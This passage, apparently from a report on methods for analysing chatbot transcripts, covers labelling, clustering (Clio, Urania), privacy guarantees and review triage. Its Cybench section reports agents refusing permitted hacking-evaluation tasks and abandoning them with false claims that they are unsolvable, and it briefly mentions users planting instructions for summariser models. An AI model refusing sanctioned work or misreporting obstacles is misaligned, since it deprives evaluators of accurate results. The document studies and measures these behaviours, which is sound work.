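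Sorting makes the signal even rarer among the conversations that a labeller leaves unflagged. In the example of 1,000 conversations, the labeller flags 8 of the 10 suicidal statements and leaves the other 2 among 960 unflagged conversations. Readers are therefore most likely to miss the signal when they check the unflagged conversations for the labeller's mistakes. If they find only one of the two missed cases, the analyst will count 9 cases and calculate the labeller's recall as 8 of 9, or 89%, when it is actually 8 of 10, or 80%.

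The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Detection of rare targets increased only when the researchers inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people whether they had been right, but this also increased false alarms.

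Epping and colleagues tried a related remedy on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. The platform mixes images that need labels with images whose answers are known, which it uses to give workers feedback. The researchers kept cancerous cells at 20% of the unlabelled images, but for some workers they raised the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images from 20% to 50%. This reduced misses, and so did asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, because a worker who would have answered "no" can report a 40% chance of cancer.

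They also used the images with known answers to correct these probabilities. If cells that the crowd rates at 30% turn out to be cancerous half the time, the correction raises 30% to 50%. This made the combined labels considerably more accurate. A company could do the same with transcripts by adding known positives to its readers' queue, but the readers would have more to read and would probably raise more false alarms.

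Seeing a claim repeatedly can also make it seem more accurate. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* found that moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. A reviewer who reads the same conspiracy theory in a hundred transcripts may start to find it plausible, which is a problem if the rubric asks whether the chatbot endorsed a falsehood.

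### What legal document review can teach

Lawyers have long faced a similar problem, because a lawsuit can require them to find every relevant document in a very large collection. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a corporate lawsuit with about 40,000 documents, or 350,000 pages. Paralegals searched the documents for words and combinations of words. Two defence lawyers judged the results and asked for further searches until they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

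The researchers then had the lawyers judge random samples of documents that the searches had not found, without telling them where the documents came from. Across 40 requests, precision averaged 79% but recall only 20%. The lawyers had seen mostly relevant documents and inferred that the search was working well, but precision does not measure how many relevant documents a search misses.

This study tested keyword search, although people often cite it as evidence about human review. Nobody in it read the whole collection. The method failed because searchers could not predict the words used in the documents. The search researcher Gerard Salton criticized the study even as a test of search, arguing that the paralegals could have achieved higher recall with broader searches if they had accepted lower precision.

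Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, made a more direct comparison. They used a 2009 exercise organised by a US government institute, in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, to answer mock legal requests. They chose two teams that combined software with human reading. The University of Waterloo team, for instance, searched for documents and judged them, used these judgements to train a program that ranked the rest, and then read from the top of the ranking. On average, the two teams read 1.9% of the collection.

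Law students and professional reviewers had judged samples of the same documents. For the comparison with people who read everything, Grossman and Cormack used those judgments to calculate how well the reviewers would have done on the full collection.

| Subject of the request | Read everything: recall | Read everything: precision | With software: recall | With software: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
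| Prepay transactions | 75.6% | 5.0% | 77.8% | 91.2% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 79.9% | 26.7% | 67.3% | 88.4% |
| Financial forecasts | 25.2% | 12.5% | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Destruction of documents | 36.9% | 25.5% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
| Football and gambling | 79.0% | 89.0% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
| Average | 59.3% | 31.7% | 76.7% | 84.7% |

The difference in average precision is very large, but the difference in average recall is not statistically significant. A precision of 5% also makes the students' reading sound less accurate than it was. By these figures, only about 2,500 documents, or 0.3% of the collection, concerned prepay transactions. Marking just 4% of the irrelevant documents by mistake would have given the students 19 false positives for every relevant document they found.

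When the topic was football, people who read everything did as well as the team that used software. This could be because football is easy to recognise, or because it was, by the same calculation, about eleven times as common as prepay transactions.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed. They judged 65% of these to be inarguable errors, such as an email in which someone says he will be shredding until 11 a.m. They attributed another 31% to misunderstanding the request, and considered only 4% open to debate. This suggests that lapses of attention matter more than unclear definitions. But the sample contained only documents that both a competing team and a senior lawyer had called relevant, so it would have left out many debatable ones. Grossman and Cormack also classified the errors themselves.

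The study has other limitations, most of which Grossman and Cormack acknowledge. They picked two of the eleven teams because these seemed most likely to beat exhaustive reading, and Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. The study therefore supports its title's claim that assisted review can be better, but doesn't show that it usually is. The reference labels are also debatable, because they began as the reviewers' own judgements and the senior lawyer reconsidered only those that a team appealed. Teams had a reason to appeal judgements that counted against them, while the reviewers could not appeal. Grossman and Cormack reply that errors nobody appealed counted in the reviewers' favour. Both effects are real, and it is hard to say which was larger. Grossman and Cormack also suspect that the reviewers would have done worse on the full collection, where relevant documents were rarer than in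 the samples, which fits the low-prevalence effect.

Some of this applies to chats. Reviewers can miss relevant conversations even if they read them all, and a reviewer who sees only flagged conversations can easily overestimate a labeller's recall, as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study did with their searches.

These percentages do not carry over to chatbot transcripts. Legal requests mostly concern what a document is about, whereas signals in chats often concern how the chatbot treats the user, perhaps over many messages. The 2009 software also needed thousands of human judgements for each request, while a language model can apply a written rubric without any. In a lawsuit, a senior lawyer's interpretation is final, but nobody has comparable authority over what counts as flattery.

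### Scoring a labeller when readers differ

Without such an authority, a labeller's score depends on whose judgement the analyst treats as correct. Grossman and Cormack describe a study by Herbert Roitblat and colleagues in which two teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. Both teams chose only 28% of the documents that at least one team called relevant. One team's labels had a recall of 77% and a precision of 61% when measured against a senior lawyer's rulings on the teams' disagreements. The same labels had a recall of 49% and a precision of 20% when measured against the documents that the company had originally handed over.

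Hicke and Tomlinson's check has the same problem. If researcher A's labels are the standard, a program that copies researcher B perfectly scores 62%. No program can match both researchers on the 38% of conversations where they differ, so a program's average agreement with the two cannot exceed 62% + 38%/2, or 81%. A score well below 100% may therefore reflect the researchers' disagreement as much as the program's mistakes.

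Before scoring anything, an analyst should find out why the readers disagreed. If one of them overlooked a passage that settles the question, another can point to it. If the rubric has a gap, someone has to fill it and the readers have to relabel the affected conversations. If they still disagree after that, forcing a consensus produces a single reference label but discards information, because a conversation that split the readers two to one then looks the same as a unanimous one.

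It is better to keep every reader's label and compare the program with each reader. In Hicke and Tomlinson's sample, kappa was 0.29 between the model and reader A, 0.12 between the model and reader B, and 0.25 between the two readers. The model agreed with A about as well as B did, which a single score would have hidden. Disagreement between readers can also be useful in triage. If one clinician in three thinks a user is in danger, that is a good reason to look again, even though a majority vote would have closed the case.

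## How do programs label and group conversations?

Programs can sort a large corpus by labelling conversations or grouping them. A labeller searches for a signal that someone has defined in advance, such as a refusal. A grouping program puts similar conversations together without a predefined signal, and people then decide which groups to examine. Labellers range from keyword searches, which cost almost nothing to run, to more expensive language models that apply a written rubric. The language models can recognise a signal in many different wordings, but their errors are harder to predict.

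### Keyword search

A keyword search returns every message that contains a word or pattern from a list. It always returns the same results for the same text, and anyone can see why it flagged a message.

Searching for fixed phrases works best on machine-generated text, such as error messages. If an AI agent tries to run a program that isn't installed, the computer usually returns "command not found". Dubois and colleagues provide a labeller that searches the agent's tool output for such messages and lists the missing commands. A language model would cost more and probably wouldn't find additional ones.

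People and chatbots word things inconsistently. A search for "kill" misses users who write "unalive" and flags users who want to kill a frozen program. A longer list of words finds more cases but also raises more false flags. For example, adding "honey" to a search for chatbots that call their users by pet names would also return many cake recipes.

### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier takes its rules from examples. Someone collects messages that people have already labelled, and a program adjusts a set of numerical weights until its output fits those labels as well as possible. In one of the simplest kinds, logistic regression, the score for a message is

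p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here each x is a feature of the message, such as how often a certain word occurs. Each w is the weight learned for that feature, and b is a constant. The score is always between 0 and 1.

Suppose a classifier for refusals has learned b = −3, with weights of 2 for "sorry", 2.5 for "can't" and −2 for "typo". A message containing "sorry" and "can't" once each scores 0.82, while one containing "sorry" and "typo" once each scores 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags only the first message. A keyword search for "sorry" would flag both. More elaborate classifiers replace the word counts with a small language model, so word order matters too, but they still return a score.

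Such classifiers take little computing power to run, and ready-made ones exist for common signals. Dubois and colleagues suggest using them for a first look at the tone, toxicity or topics of a chat corpus. Detoxify, one of the two programs that searched WildChat for toxic messages, is a ready-made classifier.

Labelling the training examples is the main expense for a new signal. At five minutes per conversation and $50 an hour, as assumed earlier, labelling 2,000 conversations costs about $8,300. If the signal occurs in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 2,000 contains only about 20 positive examples, which is very few to learn from.

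Trained classifiers typically fail on text that differs from their training examples. A toxicity classifier trained on news site comments may flag a draft of a crime novel, or miss an insult that became popular last month. Correcting these errors requires retraining the classifier on new examples, whereas a language model may need only a new sentence in its instructions.

### Language models that apply a rubric

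The third kind of labeller is a general-purpose language model that receives a rubric and some or all of a conversation, and writes an answer. The cost depends on the number of input and output tokens. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, could write short summaries of 100,000 conversations for $45, assuming 1,000 tokens of conversation, 300 of instructions and 100 of output for each. The same job would cost $540 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from that year. Both figures are far below the earlier estimate of $417,000 for human readers.

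A language model can recognise a refusal that contains none of the usual words, but it can also make errors that a keyword search cannot. Dubois and colleagues report that models sometimes label transcripts as containing content that is clearly not there. Models also sometimes refuse to analyse a transcript at all. Many design choices for such a labeller are meant to prevent these errors or make them visible.

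The analyst first has to choose the unit of analysis, which could be a single message, an exchange or a whole conversation. A failed tool call is visible in one message, but a contradiction may be visible only across the whole conversation. If the model labels single messages, the analyst also needs a rule for combining the labels. A common rule is to flag the conversation if any message in it has a flag, and Phang and colleagues warn that this favours false positives in long conversations. If the labeller wrongly flags a proportion f of messages, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in n messages is

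1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1%, this is about 10% for a conversation of 10 messages and 63% for one of 100. A labeller that seems very accurate on individual messages can therefore wrongly flag most long conversations.

Labelling a single message usually requires some of the conversation around it. Phang and colleagues give the labelling model the earlier messages, mark the final one, and instruct the model to classify only that one. In their example, the model checks whether the chatbot used a pet name. The user has just called ChatGPT a best friend, and it has replied "Neat!" The user's message gives the reply context, but the model must not count the user's affection as the chatbot's.

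The rubric should include both positive and negative examples. For refusals, a positive example might be a chatbot that declines to write a fake reference letter. A useful negative example is a chatbot that says it can't read a file because the upload failed, since the wording is similar but the chatbot is willing to help. If the labeller gives scores on a scale, the rubric should define each point, because models sometimes bunch their scores at certain values, such as the two ends. Dubois and colleagues advise putting everything that defines the signal in the rubric and using the rest of the prompt only for the procedure. Human readers can then work from the same definition.

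Dubois and colleagues recommend asking the model for an explanation before the label. A language model generates each token based on those before it, so the explanation can influence the label only if it comes first. The order matters less for models that already reason before they answer. The explanation also helps the analyst find unclear parts of the rubric.

The model should support each label by quoting the relevant passage or giving its message number. A reader can then check a flag in seconds instead of searching the transcript, and a simple program can check that the quoted words occur in it. These checks catch invented evidence but not missed signals, because the model won't quote a passage it overlooked.

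Finally, the analyst has to decide which answers flag a conversation for review. The labellers that Phang and colleagues built can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", so the analyst must decide how to treat "unsure". Tamkin and colleagues have a model rate how concerning a conversation is from 1 to 5, where 3 means it may deserve a closer look and 4 means it probably needs review. A threshold of 3 catches more worrying conversations than a threshold of 4, but gives people more to read. Some analysts ask the model how confident it is, but labels it gives with 90% confidence may be right much more or less than 90% of the time. It is safer to choose the threshold by comparing the scores with human labels.

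### A labeller for refusals

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate most of these choices by building a labeller for refusals. They divide the work into seven steps: define the purpose, organise the transcripts, read some of them, turn the purpose into specific signals, develop a labeller, validate it against human labels, and use the results. This order makes sense because someone who writes a rubric before reading any transcripts is likely to define the wrong thing.

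They wanted to find out whether they could trust the results of Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. In each challenge, an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and the score records only whether it did. An agent that refuses therefore gets the same score as one that lacks the skill. As the first section described, reading some of the failures had shown agents declining key steps.

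The researchers first searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals, but the models' wording varied, especially across generations, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. The same words also appear in messages that aren't refusals. In a hacking test, an agent may well call a piece of code dangerous while attacking it.

They then wrote four categories for a language model to choose from.

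| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| No refusal | The agent makes a serious attempt at the task |
| Partial refusal | The agent refuses to some extent but still makes real progress |
| Indirect refusal | The agent avoids the task without saying that it refuses |
| Critical refusal | The agent keeps refusing and never tries |

A yes-or-no label would have grouped an agent that hesitated and then solved the challenge with one that never started. The categories also require the labeller to read the whole transcript, because an agent may refuse in its third message and continue in its seventh. The researchers considered stopping at the first refusal to use fewer tokens, but this would have made partial refusals look like critical ones.

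They tried the labeller on 10 transcripts and then on 10 more. The model sometimes carried on with the hacking challenge instead of classifying the attempt, so they changed the prompt to make clear that its job was to grade a finished transcript.

The labeller runs in Inspect Scout, an open-source program for analysing transcripts. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the institute built the program with Meridian Labs, a software developer. Scout's language-model labellers automatically request an explanation that cites numbered messages, and repeat the request if the answer has the wrong format. The program also runs keyword searches and compares labels with human ones, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Scout*. An analyst can therefore run a cheap and an expensive labeller on the same transcripts and read the cases where they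 disagree.

To validate the refusal labeller, one of the researchers labelled transcripts by hand. They report an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples for the question of whether there was any refusal. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the number of refusals that the labeller correctly flagged, and errors are its false flags plus its misses. On 400 samples, a score of 0.998 means exactly one error and between 200 and 332 correctly flagged refusals. At least half of the sample must therefore have been refusals, assuming the researchers calculated F1 for refusals in the usual way. Accuracy on all four categories was 99.0%, or four errors.

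It is unclear which model achieved this score. Dubois and colleagues write that they validated GPT-5 as the labeller, but their next sentence attributes the score to Sonnet 4, a model from a different company. One of the names may be a mistake. The discrepancy matters because, as they warn, models can respond differently to the same rubric, and anyone who changes the model has to validate the labeller again.

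While reviewing the validation results, the researchers noticed that some agents gave up, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or something was wrong with the computer environment. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task and call it unsolvable, then reran the labeller. They report that the new wording better distinguished between kinds of non-compliance.

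The score of 0.998 comes before this change in their account, so it seems to apply to the earlier definition, which they then found incomplete. A labeller and a human can agree almost perfectly and still both miss the same cases if the rubric they follow leaves those cases out.

Under the wider definition, the labeller could record a refusal when an agent correctly says that a challenge is unsolvable because the environment is broken. Meridian Labs give an example of a labeller that could help by checking whether a misconfigured environment prevented the agent from completing its task. Running both labellers would at least show which of these cases a person should read.

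### Asking a broad question first

A language model costs more to use when there are many signals to look for. Phang and colleagues wanted to ask 25 questions about the emotional content of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, many of which had little of it. They saved money by arranging the questions in two levels.

The program applies five broad questions to every conversation, covering loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 questions are narrower. Twelve concern the user's messages, such as whether the user is seeking support; six concern the chatbot's messages, such as whether it uses pet names; and two concern an exchange between them. Each narrow question is linked to one or more broad ones, and the program applies it only if the answer to at least one of those is yes. Otherwise, the program records the answer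 to the narrow question as no.

Phang and colleagues report about 36 million classifications. If that figure leaves out the skipped questions, each conversation received roughly 12 classifications on average instead of 25.

The drawback is that a mistake at the first level carries over to the second. If the broad questions catch 80% of the conversations that contain a narrow signal, and the narrow question catches 90% of those, the overall recall is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. Some signals may also occur mostly outside the broad themes. If ChatGPT calls a user "sweetie" while explaining a spreadsheet, the answer to every broad question will probably be no, and the program will record no pet name without having checked for one. The result is better described as the rate of pet names in emotional conversations than in all conversations.

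The researchers checked each labeller against only a small set of internal examples and restricted the analysis to English. They regard the labels as a statistical description of how people use ChatGPT rather than a precise account of any one conversation. Their main finding was that, among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most triggered most of the labellers rarely or almost never, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Labelling errors would have to be very uneven across users to produce such a large difference. The caution about individual conversations matters more for Adler's test on Brooks's transcripts, which applied labellers from the same project to a single user's conversation.

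### Grouping without a preset signal

Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations with Claude, groups conversations by similarity, so it needs no preset signal. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on getting private information out of such systems, describes Clio as four models in sequence: an extractor, an embedder, a summariser and an auditor.

The extractor turns each conversation into a set of attributes, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. A program can count the turns, while a language model identifies the language or summarizes what the user wants in at most two sentences, without names. The groups depend on which attribute is used. Grouping by summaries of the user's request will put conversations about tax returns together, whereas grouping by summaries of how the user writes prompts might put the rude ones together.

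The embedder converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. These numbers are coordinates in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. A request to fix a dishwasher should be near a request to repair a washing machine, even if the two share almost no words.

Clio then divides the points into groups, or clusters, with a standard method known as k-means. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance

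Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and c(i) is the centre of its cluster. Every conversation ends up in some cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the corpus. Tamkin and colleagues use many thousands of clusters for large datasets but keep the exact numbers secret. Someone running a network of fake accounts could otherwise work out how much traffic to send without forming a cluster of its own.

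The summariser, a larger language model, names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. It then writes a short description and a name that fit the first set but not the second. Without the outside summaries, several neighbouring clusters might all get a name like "Help with programming".

Several thousand cluster names are still too many to read, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. It embeds their names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has the model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model then removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting category, and renames each category to match its contents. In a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top, the middle level has about 100 categories. An analyst can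 start from the top, or view the clusters on a map and colour them by another attribute, such as the share of refusals.

A published example from WildChat shows how much detail is lost as Clio summarizes and groups conversations. A user asked which of several issues the American colonists did not have with England, and the question ended with "(1 Point)". Clio's summary mentions multiple-choice questions about the colonies. The cluster covers answering or creating such questions on history and politics, and its top-level category covers help with academic writing, research and educational content. The "(1 Point)" suggests that the user copied the question from a graded test, but an analyst could not learn this from the summary or the category names.

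Some of this loss is deliberate, because Clio protects privacy in four layers. The extractor leaves out private details, the system discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, the summariser does the same as the extractor, and the auditor removes any cluster description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers had made the private examples by inserting fictional details into real descriptions, and real leaks may be less obvious.

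When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the auditor, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio found a large cluster of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, so even a perfect labeller would have missed the abuse by checking them one at a time. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them.

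Grouping can also expose a labeller's errors, because it reveals patterns that someone reading conversations one at a time might miss. Tamkin and colleagues measured how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations in each cluster, and compared this with Claude's ratings of how concerning they were. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. In the clusters where they disagreed, the researchers found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

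### How well does Clio group conversations?

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues created 19,476 artificial transcripts with known topics. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics, user prompts and replies for each. Clio assigned 94% of the transcripts to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in each of the 15 languages tested.

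The researchers supplied the 20 categories. Clio summarised the transcripts and formed the small clusters on its own, then chose the best category for each one. The score therefore shows that the clusters rarely mixed topics and that the model could match them to a known list, but not that Clio would have come up with a similar list itself.

The researchers judged the results by eye and found them mostly sensible, but a considerable share of the questions about geopolitics ended up in a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

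The artificial transcripts were also easier to sort than real ones. A model from the same family as those that sorted them wrote each one to fit a single topic. The categories were large, averaging 974 transcripts each, so the test did not measure accuracy on topics that come up five times in a million conversations. On a second set of 19,488 transcripts about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute this partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or handling such material.

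Clio's developers checked samples of real conversations by hand. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate, and the most common fault was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation that covered several topics. About 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there. These figures suggest that Clio groups conversations well by topic, but they don't show whether it could group them by how the chatbot behaved. If the summary records only what the user asked for, a flattering reply and a blunt one to the same question will be put in the same cluster.

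A run on 100,000 conversations would cost roughly $48.81 at 2024 prices, with $45 for writing the summaries, $3.75 for naming the clusters and six cents for building the hierarchy. This estimate assumes that conversations average only 1,000 tokens. If they averaged six turns, as in the donated ChatGPT histories described earlier, and the turns were of WildChat's average length, the total would be about $135. That is still far less than human reading would cost, so a larger budget would probably be better spent on checking the clusters than on making more of them.

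### A mathematical privacy guarantee

Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions to leave things out, and nobody can prove that they always will. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, present a system from Google that keeps the general plan of summaries, embeddings and clusters but adds differential privacy. This is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output. A method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible outputs E,

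Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The method adds random noise so that, if ε and δ are small, someone who sees the output can learn very little about whether a particular conversation was in the dataset.

Urania first summarises and embeds each conversation, as Clio does. It finds cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means, adds noise to the size of each cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model gives each one up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A language model writes the cluster's description from these keywords alone.

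The limit of five keywords caps the influence of each conversation. At the strictest setting in the experiments, the noise typically changes a count by about five. This makes little difference to a keyword that occurs 80 times in a cluster, but it hides whether a keyword occurs three times or not at all. Knop and Liu (2025) point out in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the last step also protects against users who plant instructions for the summarising model in their chats.

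Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Topic coverage in the table is the share of topics in the simplified Clio's descriptions that also appeared in Urania's. The total ε is the sum of the allowances for the clusters, their sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|
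| None | No limit | 0.907 |
| Very low | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.271 |
| High | 5 | 0.078 |

The high privacy setting leaves only 300 clusters, compared with about 3,700 at the very low setting. Even then the formal guarantee is fairly loose, because it allows one conversation to make an output up to e⁵, or about 148, times as likely. An output with a 1 in 1,000 chance without your conversation could have a chance of nearly 15% with it. This is the worst case, and the actual leakage could be far smaller.

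Knop and Liu report a simple attack for detecting whether a particular sensitive conversation was in the dataset. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Urania did better, but both scores are close to guessing. The simplified Clio lacks the real system's minimum cluster size and auditor, so the comparison is a poor guide to how much Clio itself would leak.

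Language-model judges rated Urania's descriptions better in 62–70% of comparisons, which suggests that general keywords can produce clearer descriptions. But when a model scored each description separately on how well it summarised the original conversation, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Low scores are expected when one description has to cover a whole cluster, but they make Urania's advantage less impressive.

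The guarantee also covers single conversations rather than people. Someone who discusses the same illness in 20 conversations has much weaker protection, because the worst-case ε for the 20 combined is 20 times as large. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem. Adding more noise would be a straightforward solution, but topic coverage is already low at the stricter settings.

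## How is it decided which conversations a person reads?

A language model can label a million short conversations for a few hundred dollars, but people still have limited time to read them. Triage allocates that time, and the order of the queue matters because readers often run out of time before they reach the end.

### A rare signal makes a long queue

Suppose 1,500 of a service's 1,000,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, a rate that matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for ChatGPT's weekly users. A labeller with 90% recall flags 1,350 of them. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985. The review queue contains 11,335 users, of whom about 12% show these signs.

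The general formula, with π for prevalence, r for recall and s for specificity, is

precision = rπ / (rπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

When prevalence (π) is low, precision depends far more on specificity (s) than on recall. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add 150 true cases to the queue, but precision would still be about 13%. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% would remove almost 9,000 false flags and increase precision to 57%.

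At five minutes per user, the queue takes about 945 hours to read. If the million users are one week's traffic, that is full-time work for 24 people.

### Moving the threshold

A labeller that gives scores can produce many queues from the same users, depending on the threshold. The table shows four thresholds for the labeller in this example. The recall and specificity figures are invented, but the trade-off between them is realistic.

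| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | Cases found | False flags | Precision | Reading hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 96% | 97% | 1,440 | 29,955 | 5% | 2,616 |
| Medium | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 945 |
| High | 77% | 99.8% | 1,155 | 1,997 | 37% | 263 |
| Very high | 62% | 99.95% | 930 | 499 | 65% | 119 |

The average cost per case understates the cost of finding the last few. At the very high threshold, readers spend about eight minutes per case found. Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds 195 more people and takes another 682 hours, or three and a half hours each. Lowering it from medium to low finds only 90 more, at nearly 19 hours each. At $50 an hour, each of those 90 costs about $930 in wages.

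Many people would pay $930 to find someone who is planning suicide. But the same hours might do more good if spent, for example, reading the flagged conversations more carefully or following up on cases already found. A team with a fixed number of readers often has to set the threshold so that it can finish the queue, so whether a person reads a particular message may depend on how busy the week is.

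### Putting the queue in order

Suppose the team has 400 hours for the medium queue, enough to review 4,800 of its 11,335 users. If readers start with the highest scores, they will find at least 1,155 cases, about twice the roughly 570 they would find in random order with the same labeller, because everyone above the high threshold comes first.

A score usually estimates how likely it is that the signal is present, which is different from how serious the case is. One conversation may be 90% likely to contain a passing remark about death, while another is 30% likely to contain a plan for tonight. Most people would open the second one first. A simple rule that takes this into account is

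priority = p × h / m

where p is the probability that the signal is present, h is the harm that a reader could help prevent, and m is the reading time in minutes. If the plan counts as 20 times as serious as the remark and both conversations take five minutes, the plan gets a priority of 1.2 and the remark 0.18.

There is no neutral way to choose the figure of 20. Dividing by reading time also gives long conversations low priority. Allan Brooks's transcripts would take about 70 hours to read, so the rule ranks them 840 times lower than an equally worrying conversation that takes five minutes to read. A team can avoid this by reading only the passages around the flags at first, though these may lack the context that explains them. Under strict ordering by severity, the mildest cases may never reach a reader. Setting aside some hours for old or random items prevents this.

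Ordering by uncertainty serves a different purpose. A labeller learns little from a human label that confirms a score of 0.99, and much more from a label on a conversation that it scored 0.5. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.29 bits at p = 0.95. Reading the most uncertain conversations first is a sensible way to improve a labeller or find gaps in its rubric, but a poor way to find people in danger, since it puts the clearest cases near the end. It also overlooks conversations that the labeller has confidently misjudged.

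The team must also decide whether each item in the queue is a message or an account. If each of the 11,335 users had four flagged messages, a queue of messages would have 45,340 items, and four readers might each see one message from the same person. Queueing by account gives one reader all four messages, which is quicker and makes a gradual change easier to notice, but it requires a rule for combining message scores. Ranking accounts by their highest score or number of flags favours heavy users, who have more chances to be flagged by mistake. Ranking by the share of flagged messages can give a low rank to an account with one explicit statement among a thousand questions about homework.

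### Cascades

A cascade runs an inexpensive labeller on every conversation and passes only the ones it flags to a more expensive labeller. Phang and colleagues' two levels of questions, described in the previous section, are one example. The last stage can be a person who reads the conversations that are still flagged.

In the running example, an expensive language model could check the 11,335 users that the first labeller flagged. If it keeps 90% of the true cases and rejects 90% of the false flags, it passes on 1,215 true cases and about 1,000 false ones. Reading these takes 185 hours, compared with 945 for all the flagged users. Raising the first labeller's threshold to high instead would find fewer cases and take 263 hours. Running the expensive model on only the flagged users, who are about 1% of the total, costs about 1% as much as running it on everyone.

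The cascade's overall recall is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The first labeller misses 150 of the 1,500 people, and the language model misses another 135. Even a perfect model followed by perfect readers could find only 1,350, because the other 150 never reach them.

Those 150 users are also the hardest to find later. They are among 988,665 unflagged users, so a random sample of 500 has less than an 8% chance of including any of them. The 135 that the language model rejected are among only 9,121 users, so a sample of 500 from that group would include about seven. An analyst who checks only the later stage will see errors there and may wrongly conclude that it is the weak point.

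For this reason the first stage should usually have a low threshold. At the low setting in the table, it misses only 60 people and sends 31,395 users to the language model. Labelling one short conversation for each of these users would cost about $170 at the 2024 price for the larger model in Tamkin and colleagues' estimate. Labelling one for each of the million users would cost $5,400, equal to about 108 hours of a reader's wages, so a research project of this size may not need a cheap first stage. For a company with 900 million users, labelling one short conversation per user would cost nearly $5 million, and many people have several conversations a day.

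*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic uses to defend against attempts to get dangerous information out of its models. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange, and a second one, which uses more computation, examines those that look suspicious. Together with other changes to the classifiers, this reduced the computation needed by a factor of 40 compared with the researchers' baseline, while the system refused 0.05% of real traffic. The refusal rate sets an upper limit on how often the system wrongly refuses ordinary users, but it doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the first classifier misses.

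A second stage helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If both models mistake crime novels for threats, the second will confirm the first's false flags, and the readers will have almost as much to read as before.

### Letting each decision reorder the rest

Continuous active learning, a method from legal review, reorders the queue as people read, unlike most of the queues described so far. Much as in the University of Waterloo team's work on the Enron emails, a program first learns from reviewers' initial judgements and ranks the remaining documents. Reviewers then judge the top-ranked documents, and the program retrains on their decisions and updates the ranking. This repeats until hardly any of the top-ranked documents are relevant.

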